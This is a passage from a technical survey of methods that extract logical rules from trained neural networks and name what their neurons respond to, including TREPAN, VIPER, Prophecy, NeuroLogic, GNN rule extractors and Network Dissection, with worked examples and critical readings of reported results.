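IF P ≤ −0.372 THEN output = 0, OTHERWISE output = 1

IF Q ≤ 0.223 THEN P ≤ −0.372

IF Q > 0.746 THEN P ≤ −0.372

IF both inputs are 0 THEN Q ≤ 0.223

IF both inputs are 1 THEN Q > 0.746

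If the inputs are 0 and 1, none of the last four rules applies, so the program cannot derive P ≤ −0.372 and the output is 1. The rules also show that when the inputs are equal, Q is low in one case and high in the other, and P responds to both extremes in the same way.

Trieu and Son used the same kind of ten-feature XOR data as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. They report that five networks, each with one hidden layer, were between 95.1% and 96.3% accurate. The extracted programs were between 92.6% and 94.0% accurate, and a decision tree trained directly on the data was 84.4% accurate. When they ran ECLAIRE on one of these networks, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across five splits of the data, and their own system was more stable. On a harder version, where the label depended on three features, the networks were 90.3% to 92.3% accurate and the programs only 80.7% to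 83.4%.

The reported fidelity is the program's accuracy as a percentage of the network's, not how often the two agree. In one of the harder tests, the network was 91.9% accurate and the program 83.4%. The ratio is about 91%, but the actual rate of agreement could be anywhere from 75.3%, if they never erred on the same example, to 91.5%, if the program was wrong wherever the network was. The tests used only two artificial datasets, so it is still unknown how well the method works on real data or with many layers.

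### Asking the network for more labels

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995, ignores the hidden neurons and trains a decision tree on the network's outputs. Its main innovation is to query the network on new inputs. In an ordinary decision tree, each test divides the training examples, so few are left for choosing the tests near the bottom. If we had 20 recorded pairs of readings for the two-sensor alarm, perhaps five would have a > 0.75, which is too few to find a good threshold for b. TREPAN can generate as many more such pairs as it needs and use the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

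The tree grows in order of expected benefit. For each leaf that it could split, TREPAN calculates

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at that leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits that one first. The tests can have the M-of-N form. A branch stops growing when the program is confident that almost all inputs arriving there get the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

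Craven and Shavlik tried this on networks with at most one hidden layer and measured the results on new examples:

| Task | Fidelity | Tree accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% |

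The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used 10 tests and C4.5's used 155, although each M-of-N test can involve several features. TREPAN's much lower fidelity for promoters is not comparable with the 99% for M-of-N rules, because it was measured on new examples from a larger and more varied dataset, while the 99% was measured on training examples.

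TREPAN generates inputs by picking each feature's value separately, according to how often it occurs in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality. A medical dataset might yield a patient with the height of a toddler and the weight of an adult. The network gives an answer for such a patient too, and the tree may use some of its few tests to reproduce that answer.

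### Turning a policy into a tree

The same approach can simplify a system trained by reinforcement learning, with the complication that, in a game, each action affects which situations come next. A tree trained only on recordings of the network's play learns nothing about situations the network never gets into. One mistake can then take the tree into such a situation, where it makes more mistakes.

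DAGGER, an earlier algorithm, addresses this by letting the tree play. It records the situations that the tree gets into, labels each one with the action the network would have chosen, adds these examples to the data, and trains a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add a way to concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state s the weight

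max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions there. The robot in the corridor shows how this works. In square 1, going right is worth 8.1 and going left 7.29, so the weight is 0.81. In square 3, next to the charger, the values are 10 and 8.1, and the weight is 1.9. If the robot visits both squares equally often, VIPER includes square 3 in the training data more than twice as often as square 1. In a game where one wrong move ends everything, the contrast is far greater. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best of its trees.

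Bastani and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's, and matched the original networks' perfect scores on all three tasks. For Atari Pong, the tree received the game state as a short list of quantities. Working from raw pixels would be much harder.

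They wanted trees mainly so that they could prove things about them. In simplified Pong, they tried to prove that the tree never misses the ball, but the checking program found a starting position from which it does. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. Such a proof applies to the tree and not to the network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree to play.

People still cannot follow VIPER's deeper trees by hand, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so some of their complexity is unnecessary.

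### What the rules reveal about the inside

Input-output extraction can't distinguish networks that give the same answers, such as the two versions of the alarm network. Given the same queries, TREPAN would produce the same tree for both. A layer-by-layer method could find "h1 > 0.5 OR h2 > 0.5" in the original. In the three-neuron version, it would find a simple condition for only one of the two directions, because that version has no neuron for "b is higher than a".

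But some layer-by-layer rules don't describe how a network works. KT and the M-of-N method derive rules from the weights, so their rules depend on connections that exist in the network. From CRED onward, most methods instead fit trees to recorded activations. In effect, this is input-output extraction applied to one part of the network at a time, and it has the same weakness. Suppose two hidden neurons always turn on together in the training data, but only one influences the output. A tree can predict the output equally well from either, so it may use the one that has no effect.

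Substitution also removes much of the information gained from the inner layers. ECLAIRE's final rules, like TREPAN's, mention only inputs. Using the hidden layers to find these rules made a large difference for XOR, but a reader of the finished rules cannot tell which neurons were involved.

xDNN(ASP) keeps the neurons in its rules, and Trieu and Son used this to estimate which of them matter. In a network with 128 hidden neurons, only a few appeared often in the extracted program. They then trained a new network with 10 hidden neurons, which was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original. This shows that 10 neurons are enough for the task. It does not show that the other 118 were idle in the original network, since a large network can spread over many neurons a calculation that a small one could do with a few. A more direct test would be to switch those neurons off in the original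 and see whether its answers change.

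## Finding groups of neurons that imply an output

Instead of describing every hidden layer, as layer-by-layer methods do, or none, as input-output methods do, one can pick a single layer and look for a group of its neurons whose joint state goes with a particular output. The network calculates the activations, so this approach doesn't need rules for the earlier layers. That makes it practical for much larger networks, including ones that classify photographs. But the resulting rules describe neurons, and translating them into terms people understand is a separate task.

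### Rules from a decision tree over neurons

Prophecy dates from 2019, and Gopinath and colleagues released a fully automated version in 2025. The user first chooses the property that the rules should predict, such as "the network outputs 5" or "the network correctly outputs 5". Prophecy then trains a decision tree on the activations of one layer to predict that property. A path through the tree becomes a rule only if all the training examples that follow it have the same label. Prophecy stores the number of these examples as the rule's support.

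By construction, these rules make no mistakes on the training examples, so their quality can only be measured on new examples. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that have the predicted property. Recall is the share of inputs with that property that satisfy the rule. The table gives both figures for three rules from a network that classifies handwritten digits and ends with a layer of 32 neurons followed by a layer of 10.

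| Prediction | Conditions | Support | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read as 2 | 15 on/off states, 32-neuron layer | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly read as 5 | 12 thresholds, 10-neuron layer | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misread | 7 thresholds, 32-neuron layer | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 2 requires seven neurons to be on and eight to be off, and the other 17 can be either. It is reliable but covers less than a fifth of the 2s, so a full description of how the network recognises a 2 needs other rules.

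The rule for 5 looks much better but is less informative. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts an upper limit on each of the other nine neurons. The final layer has one neuron per digit, so their values are apparently the scores from which the network picks its answer. A high score for 5 without high scores for the other digits is close to the definition of answering 5.

The third rule picks out images that the network misclassifies. It covers about half of the errors in the training data but only 30% of those on new images. Of the new images that the rule flags, the network classifies one in five correctly.

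### What a proof covers

A rule with 100% precision on test images could still fail on other images. Prophecy therefore uses Marabou to try to prove its rules. Marabou is a program that searches for a network input meeting given constraints and can sometimes prove that none exists. For each label, Prophecy takes the rule with the highest support and limits the search to a box around the examples that satisfy the rule.

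In the two-sensor alarm, suppose the rule is "IF h1 > 0.5 THEN alarm", and its support consists of the readings (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1), for which h1 is 0.7 and 0.6. Prophecy takes the lowest and highest value of every input and every neuron in the layer, so a is between 0.7 and 0.9, b between 0.1 and 0.2, and h1 between 0.6 and 0.7. Marabou then searches for a pair of readings within all these limits that leaves the alarm silent. There is none, which proves the rule within these limits.

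The proof does not cover every pair that satisfies the rule. The readings (1, 0) also give an alarm but lie outside the limits for a and b. The readings (0.9, 0.1) are within those limits but make h1 equal to 0.8, which is outside the limits for the neuron.

With ten digits, Marabou runs nine searches, one for each wrong answer. If any search finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the box. It first fixes the layer's neurons at their values for a single supporting example, and then fixes the inputs at that example's values too. The box then contains only one image, whose output is already known, so the proof cannot fail. A "proved" rule may therefore hold throughout a region around thousands of images, or for only one image.

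For the digit 5, Marabou completed the proof on the full box in 15 seconds. If the ten neurons are the scores, Marabou had little or nothing to analyse between them and the answer. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer and was harder to prove. Marabou proved that no image in the box makes the network answer any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

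These proofs cover what the network outputs, not whether the output is correct. The rule for 5 came from images that the network classified correctly, but Marabou can only check that the network outputs 5, not whether an unseen image in the box really shows a 5. Gopinath and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section from five measurements. They wanted to prove that its error stays below 0.192, but that would require the true noise level for every possible input. Instead, they checked that the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of predictions for the supporting examples.

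### Uses of the rules, and a test on a larger model

Some uses of Prophecy, such as splitting a difficult proof in two, do not require anyone to understand the neurons. Suppose engineers want to show that a collision-avoidance network for drones always gives a certain instruction when another aircraft is in certain positions. They can look for a pattern in a middle layer, prove that those positions always produce the pattern, and then prove that the pattern always leads to the instruction. Each proof involves only part of the network, and the engineers can reuse the second one for other positions that produce the same pattern.

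The rules can also help explain a single decision. Starting from an image that satisfies a proved rule, a program drops one pixel value at a time and uses Marabou to check whether the remaining pixels still guarantee the neuron pattern. The pixels left at the end are a sufficient reason for the output, though not necessarily the smallest one.

The rules can also be used to monitor a network while it is running. Prophecy learns rules for right and wrong answers at several layers. It labels a new input "correct" if the input satisfies more rules for right answers, "incorrect" if it satisfies more rules for wrong answers, and "uncertain" if there is a tie. Researchers have used similar rules to detect inputs that carry a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, and to decide which weights to change when repairing a network.

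Gopinath and colleagues also tried to predict the errors of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can sort pictures into cars and trucks by checking which of two captions fits better, and it was right for 98.12% of 5,173 pictures. They took 400 pictures that it got right and the 97 that it got wrong, and for each picture recorded 263,168 activations from one layer. Even with this much data, finding rules took 81 seconds.

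The rules were weak. The best rule for right answers had a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 69% on new pictures. These percentages imply that the network got 100 test pictures right and 49 wrong, so 67.1% of its answers were right overall. It was no more likely to be right on a picture that satisfied the rule than on any other. The best rule for wrong answers applied to 11 test pictures. The network got four of them wrong, and chance alone would give between three and four errors.

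With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only about 350 training pictures, a tree program can easily find a few neurons that separate the two groups by coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues think the rules show potential. A second attempt, with separate labels for cars and trucks, did somewhat better. Its rules for correctly classified pictures had a precision of about 59%, compared with 34% by chance, but part of that gain may come from telling cars from trucks rather than right answers from wrong ones.

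### Combining conditions with "or"

NeuroLogic starts from class patterns, which record the neurons that are on or off for nearly all inputs of a class. There are two versions of the method. The original comes from *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, and Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, later simplified it. The original has five steps before any translation into inputs:

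1. **Compute the class patterns** for one layer.
2. **Find class-specific neurons**, which are on in the pattern of one class but not in the others.
3. **Go back one layer** and find the neurons that contribute most to each class-specific neuron.
4. **Choose a threshold** for each contributor by maximising purity. "Neuron 3 has reached its threshold" is then a condition, which we can call P3.
5. **List the combinations.** The program checks which conditions hold for each training example of the class. Every distinct combination becomes one alternative, and "or" joins the alternatives into a rule.

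Suppose a class has three conditions, P1, P2 and P3, and three training examples. Only P1 and P2 hold for the first two examples, and only P1 and P3 hold for the last. The rule is "(P1 AND P2 AND NOT P3) OR (P1 AND NOT P2 AND P3)". Unlike a class pattern, such a rule can describe a class that arises in several ways.

For the network that identifies iris species, this procedure produced eight conditions. P3, P4, P10 and P11 are typical of *setosa*, while P5, P6, P8 and P9 are typical of *virginica*. The 120 training flowers showed these combinations:

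| Combination | *Setosa* | *Versicolor* | *Virginica* |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3, P4, P10 and P11 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| P3, P10 and P11, not P4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None of the eight | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| P5 only | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| P9 only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P5 and P6 only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P5, P6, P8 and P9 | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| P5, P6 and P9, not P8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Geng and colleagues merged these by hand into three short rules:

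IF P3 AND P10 AND P11 THEN *setosa*

IF P5 AND P6 AND P9 THEN *virginica*

IF none of P3, P4, P8, P10 and P11 holds THEN *versicolor*

*Versicolor* has no conditions of its own, as its class pattern suggested. The combinations misclassify two *versicolor* training flowers and one of the 30 test flowers, the same numbers as the network. The merged rules are slightly looser. One training flower and two test flowers have P5, P6 and P9 but not P8, so they satisfy the rules for both *virginica* and *versicolor* unless one of the *setosa* conditions holds for them.

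Geng and colleagues translated the rules into flower measurements by using an optimisation program to search for ranges that match the conditions. For *setosa*, one test on petal length was enough. For *virginica*, the program found two combinations of petal length and petal width. The translated rules were 95.83% accurate, compared with 96.67% for an ordinary decision tree, which also begins with petal length. For data this simple, a decision tree is enough if the only goal is a good classifier.

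### Digits and photographs

Geng and colleagues then applied NeuroLogic to a network for handwritten digits with four layers of 256 neurons. In its second hidden layer, each digit had about nine class-specific neurons on average, ranging from 14 for the digit 0 to one for the digit 8. The main contributors to these neurons overlapped a lot, which left about 18 conditions per digit. After Geng and colleagues removed combinations in which fewer than three conditions held, each digit still had 1,636.5 alternatives on average.

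The rules give an answer only if an image matches an alternative for exactly one digit. If it matches several digits, the program reports the matches and leaves the decision to a person, which Geng and colleagues consider safer than forcing a choice. They did the same kind of analysis for ResNet50, a well-known network for classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection. There they used the output layer, so each class had one class-specific neuron, its own output, and 15 conditions from the layer before. The accuracies were as follows:

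| Data | Network | Rules | Alternatives per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, training images | 99.09% | 91.32% | 1,636.5 |
| Digits, test images | 97.64% | 89.38% | 1,636.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |

(The paper also gives an accuracy of 97.52% for the rules on all 60,000 training digits, without explaining why it differs from 91.32%.)

These figures are high for a set of logical rules. They measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but the two are close for the digits. The network misread only 2.36% of the test images, so the rules must have agreed with it on between 87.0% and 91.7% of them. For ImageNet, the network was wrong so often that the agreement could have been anywhere from 47.4% to 95.1%.

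Readability is a bigger problem. If every alternative for a digit mentions all 18 conditions, the rule for one digit contains almost 30,000 conditions. The ten digits together have about 16,000 alternatives for 60,000 training images, an average of fewer than four images per alternative. Such a rule is more like a lookup table of combinations that have occurred before than a general description of what makes a 5. It generalised, losing only two percentage points on new images, but a person could not learn much by reading it.

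The revised version addresses this with a decision tree that condenses the list. It also drops the search for class-specific neurons and their contributors, and simply keeps the neurons with the highest purity for each class. Geng and colleagues compared it with ECLAIRE and with CGXplain, a method from 2023 that selects rules by linear programming. The table gives fidelity, with the average number of alternatives in brackets:

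| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with extra features | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 90.3% (10.8) |
| Breast cancer, receptor subtype | 94.7% (48.3) | 94.7% (5.9) | 92.7% (5.8) |
| Breast cancer, tissue subtype | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 92.0% (3.6) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 87.4% (392.2) | 91.5% (7.4) | 90.8% (6.0) |

NeuroLogic needs far fewer alternatives than ECLAIRE and about as many as CGXplain. Its clearest advantage is speed, as it took 6 seconds on the receptor task, while ECLAIRE took about two minutes and CGXplain almost eight. Its fidelity is the highest of the three on one task and the lowest on two, so working with a single layer saves time without making the rules more faithful.

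### From conditions to pixels and objects

A rule about P4 and P166 does not explain much until someone finds out what those neurons respond to. The conditions for digits concern neurons in the first hidden layer, each of which has one weight per pixel. Arranged as a 28 by 28 picture, each neuron's weights form a template. The templates for P4 and P166 both look like a 1, but one leans left and the other leans right. P35 matches the upper half of a 5, and P197 the lower half.

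Geng and colleagues turned this observation into a rule about pixels. A condition counts as true if enough of the image's bright pixels fall where the neuron has high weights. The whole chain from pixels to digit then consists of explicit rules. Its accuracy is 83.44%, about 14 percentage points below the network's test accuracy of 97.64%. Roughly six of those points come from translating the conditions into pixel rules.

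Templates do not work for ResNet50, whose conditions depend on many earlier layers. There, Geng and colleagues masked parts of a photograph and checked whether a condition changed from true to false. If it did, they took the masked region to be what the neuron responds to. People then looked at the regions for many photographs and named them. This produced rules such as:

IF nose AND ears AND legs THEN English springer

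IF tires AND truck body AND truck head THEN garbage truck

The first rule covers all 892 photographs of English springers, a breed of dog, and the second covers 779 of 904 garbage trucks. These figures measure recall, not how often the rules are wrong. As written, the first rule would apply to almost any dog. The neurons presumably respond to something more specific than "nose", such as the look of a springer's nose, but the name leaves that out.

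The names are also inconsistent. P538 responds to windows and doors in church photographs and to windshields in truck photographs, though Geng and colleagues treat these as similar structural elements. Their descriptions of P1196 are harder to reconcile. In one place they say it responds to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and nearby buildings, and in another they say it responds to the body of the truck. Both may be true of different photographs, but then a rule that translates P1196 as "truck body" could be wrong.

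### Rules for networks that read graphs

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. For example, a molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A graph neural network, or GNN, keeps a separate list of activations for every node. In a common type, each layer updates the activations hᵥ of a node v from those of its neighbours:

new hᵥ = ReLU(W · Σ h_w / √(dᵥ d_w))

The sum runs over v and its neighbours w. W is a table of weights, and d is the number of neighbours a node has, plus one. After three layers, an atom's activations depend on all the atoms up to three bonds away. The network then combines the activations of all the nodes to classify the whole graph.

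In a graph neural network, a molecule with 20 atoms has 20 activation patterns in each layer, one per node, so a rule has the form "IF at least one node has these neurons on THEN the network gives this class". *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIDE-GNN, a method that searches for such rules. Its small example has four graphs and six neurons per node. Neurons 1 and 6 are on together in two nodes of the first graph and one node of the second, but in no node of the third or fourth. The network puts the first two graphs in class 1 and the others in class 0, so "neurons 1 and 6 on" is a rule for class 1 with a support of two graphs.

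Neuron 1 alone would separate these four graphs just as well. INSIDE-GNN still prefers the longer rule, because it looks for combinations that are surprising given what is already known. At the start, it knows only how often each neuron is on and how many neurons each node has on. From this it estimates the probability of every activation. For the two graphs in the example, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.34 in one node and 0.99 and 0.47 in the other, so the surprise is

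−log₂(0.72 × 0.34 × 0.99 × 0.47) = 3.13 bits

To favour short rules, the method divides the surprise by 1 plus 0.6 times the number of neurons in the rule, which gives 3.13 / 2.2 = 1.42. It then subtracts the same score for the other class, which is zero here. Neuron 1 alone would score only about 0.3, because it is on so often that finding it on is unsurprising.

After choosing the best rule, INSIDE-GNN sets the probabilities of the activations covered by that rule to 1. They no longer count as surprising, so the next rule has to describe something else. This avoids the thousands of near-duplicates that searches for frequent patterns tend to return. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues stop after ten rules per layer and class, or earlier if no remaining rule scores above 10.

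To translate a rule, the method compares the nodes that satisfy it with those that do not. It looks for differences in simple properties, such as the number of neighbours or triangles, or for a small subgraph that surrounds many of the nodes that satisfy the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested it on GNNs with three layers of 20 neurons, trained on five collections of real molecules and one of artificial graphs. Finding the rules took from a few minutes to two days. They report up to 200% higher fidelity than earlier methods when using the rules to explain single decisions, but this is a relative improvement, so fidelity can still be low if the earlier methods scored poorly.

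### Checking the translated rule

Rules for graphs can go wrong in translation even when they match the network well before it. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, found this in GraphTrail, an earlier method that builds rules from abstract concepts and then draws a subgraph for each concept. For molecules, some of its drawings were chemically impossible, with hydrogen atoms in rings, for example. The cause was a step that attached atoms to the wrong places in the structure, which GraphTrail's developers acknowledged as a bug. Its fidelity scores did not reveal the problem, because they measured the abstract concepts and not the drawings that a chemist would see. (How common such drawings were is less clear. The introduction to *LOGICXGNN* states that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for one dataset was valid, but a later table gives 61.9% for the same dataset and 0% for another.)

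LogicXGNN is meant to prevent this by including the structure in every condition. Each condition combines the shape of the network of neighbours around a node with the on/off states of a few informative neurons in that node. To find these neurons and their thresholds, the program averages each neuron's activation over all the nodes of a graph and trains a decision tree on the averages. It then applies the same thresholds to single nodes. A second decision tree predicts the neural network's output from the conditions that occur in each graph.

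In their worked example, a GNN with one layer classifies five small graphs. The first tree selects one neuron with a threshold of 0.18, and combining its state with the shapes around the nodes gives six conditions. The second tree needs only one of them:

IF p3 occurs THEN class 1, OTHERWISE class 0

The shape in p3 is a node with two neighbours, and no other condition has that shape. The rule therefore translates to "IF some node has exactly two neighbours THEN class 1". Conditions p1 and p2 have the same shape but different neuron states. In such cases, a further tree distinguishes the conditions by their input features. Here, the central node is of type A for p1 and type B for p2.

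Geng and colleagues measured fidelity on the translated rules. An input counted as a match only if it satisfied the rule for exactly one class and the network predicted that class. They also weighted the classes equally, regardless of size, so always giving the same answer scores 50% when there are two classes.

| Data | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs with planted shapes | 82.7% | 79.8% | 31.1% |
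| Molecules, entry into the brain | 85.3% | 50.0% | no rules |
| Molecules, causing mutations | 81.4% | 65.9% | 39.0% |
| Molecules, anticancer activity | 73.8% | 60.0% | 9.6% |
| Film casts | 74.2% | 35.4% | 0.0% |

GraphTrail scores 50% on the brain-entry task because the subgraphs in its rules match no real molecule, so every molecule is put in the same class. With GLGExplainer, another earlier method, the rules for both classes often apply to the same graph, which counts as a failure.

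The comparison is somewhat uneven because a condition in LogicXGNN holds if the graph contains one of the recorded subgraphs or satisfies the more general rule about features, while the other methods have to match a subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report the best result over several tree depths. Even so, the differences on the real datasets are large. LogicXGNN was also between 33 and 127 times as fast as GraphTrail, although on the mutation data it was only slightly faster than GLGExplainer. It finished on three much larger collections of social networks, while neither of the other methods did so within 12 hours. Its fidelity on those collections ranged from 59.7% to 87.4%, and the lowest score was not far above what a constant answer would get.

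The artificial graphs allow a stricter test, because their makers know the correct rule. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three planted shapes (house, wheel and grid). With a tree of depth 5, LogicXGNN found combinations corresponding to "house and wheel" and "wheel and grid". At depth 10 it recovered the complete rule. This is good evidence that the method can find real structure, at least when that structure is a short logical formula.

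The rules also depend on the training run. When Geng and colleagues repeated the whole process with different random seeds, including training the GNN, 60% of the subgraphs for entry into the brain and 67% of those for mutations stayed the same. The other methods were less consistent, but a chemist who studied only one run might still mistake an effect of the random seed for a property of the molecules.

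LogicXGNN can in principle also explain how a GNN classifies single nodes, such as papers in a citation network, but its developers did not test this. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) tested it against its own method, AXSGC, using a simplified GNN without ReLU between its layers. On three citation networks, LogicXGNN reached a fidelity of 69.7% to 78.6% with 153 to 445 rules, while AXSGC reached 83.5% to 99.9% with 31 to 77 rules.

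These figures are hard to compare because AXSGC has an advantage. For each paper, it first calculates a set of words, in that paper and those linked to it, that is sufficient for the network's answer. Its rules then use only those words. The choice of words depends on the answer, so Cavalcante and Rocha have to run the network on a paper and explain its answer before their rules can predict it.

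## What the neurons in a rule stand for

A rule extracted from an image classifier might read "IF neuron 12 is on AND neuron 40 is off THEN dog". Engineers can use it to predict the network's answers, but it doesn't explain why the network classifies a picture as a dog, because it doesn't show what each neuron responds to. The rule makes sense if neuron 12 responds to floppy ears and neuron 40 to whiskers. But the same rule could come from a network in which neuron 12 responds to lawns and neuron 40 to sofas. That network has learned where people photograph dogs, and it may not recognise one in a living room.

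Chris Olah, in an informal note on reverse-engineering neural networks, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program and its neurons to variables. A programmer who finds the line "if v12 and not v40" in such a program has to work out what v12 and v40 hold to understand it. For NeuroLogic's rules about photographs, people worked out what the neurons stood for by looking at masked pictures and naming the parts. Other methods assign the names automatically.

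### Overlap with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named the neurons of convolutional networks by comparing them with Broden, a collection of images whose pixels carry labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. A convolutional neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations. For each neuron, the program finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole collection. The places above the threshold form the neuron's region. The program then compares this region with the region of each concept:

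IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose that, over all the images, a neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,500, and they overlap on 500. The IoU is 500 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 500) = 0.25. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

This cut-off is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each pass it if they share just 77. But a low score does not always mean a poor match, because the neuron's region covers only about 0.5% of the images by design. A concept that covers 5% of them cannot score much above 0.1, even if the neuron's region lies entirely inside it.

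Bau and colleagues had human raters check the names for neurons in a network that classifies places. In its last convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 neurons. For these, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. The program can only assign labels from Broden, so it named one neuron "crosswalk" where people saw horizontal lines.

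Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts match single neurons better than they match mixtures of neurons. If two activations x and y are replaced with the mixtures 0.8x + 0.6y and −0.6x + 0.8y, and the next layer undoes the mixing, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. When they mixed all 256 neurons at random in this way, the number of different concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. So training produced the match between neurons and concepts, and an equally accurate network could lack it.

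This supports writing rules about neurons, but it only shows that neurons are better than random mixtures of them. A well-chosen mixture can be better than a single neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the mixtures along which activations vary most. In AlexNet, the type of network Bau and colleagues had used, the principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret.

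### A formula for each neuron

A single label is often too narrow or too broad to describe a neuron, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses logical formulas over concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A beam search finds the formula for each neuron. It starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU, extends each with "and", "or" or "and not" and another concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

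The best single label for one neuron in an image classifier was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places but excluded football fields. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label available.

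Formulas with up to ten concepts raised the average IoU over all the neurons in the layer from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that 69% of the neurons responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, and the other 31% to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful neurons, the connection was visual and hard to see from the words alone. For example, the three concepts in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

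The same method revealed shortcuts in a network that classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron pushed the network towards "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Others responded to words such as "sleeping" in the second sentence, because many contradictions in the training data happened to contain them. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the *less* accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was on (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). A readable condition in a rule can therefore indicate that the network is using a shortcut.

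Names like these also depend on the threshold. In the image classifier, "sports ground" describes the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, but an extracted rule may require only that the neuron is above zero, which can be true of many other pictures. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) address this by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each. One would then translate a rule using the formula for the range its condition covers.

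Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, solved this by calculating limits on the IoU that each partial formula could still reach. If one formula is certain to reach 0.06 and another cannot exceed 0.05 however it is extended, the program can drop the second without testing its extensions. On the most complicated dataset, this method took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search.

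Beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The best formulas were only slightly better, though. In the first network, they raised the average IoU of the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077. A better search therefore closes little of the gap between the formulas and the neurons' activations, and the rest must come from missing concepts or from the neurons themselves.

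Some corrections still change the meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no pictures of a ball pit in a dining room. The new method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and does not exclude that case.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) deals with the missing concepts by letting users name any concept, such as "vertical rails", and using another AI model to mark where it occurs in the images. This removes the dependence on human labels, but any mistakes the other model makes carry over into the formulas.

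### Neurons with several meanings

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. If a rule for "cat" includes the condition "this neuron is on", that condition does not necessarily mean that the picture shows a cat's face.

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Four neurons, for example, have six possible pairs:

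| Concept | Neurons that are on |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 1 and 3 |
| Violin | 1 and 4 |
| Dog | 2 and 3 |
| Bridge | 2 and 4 |
| Bread | 3 and 4 |

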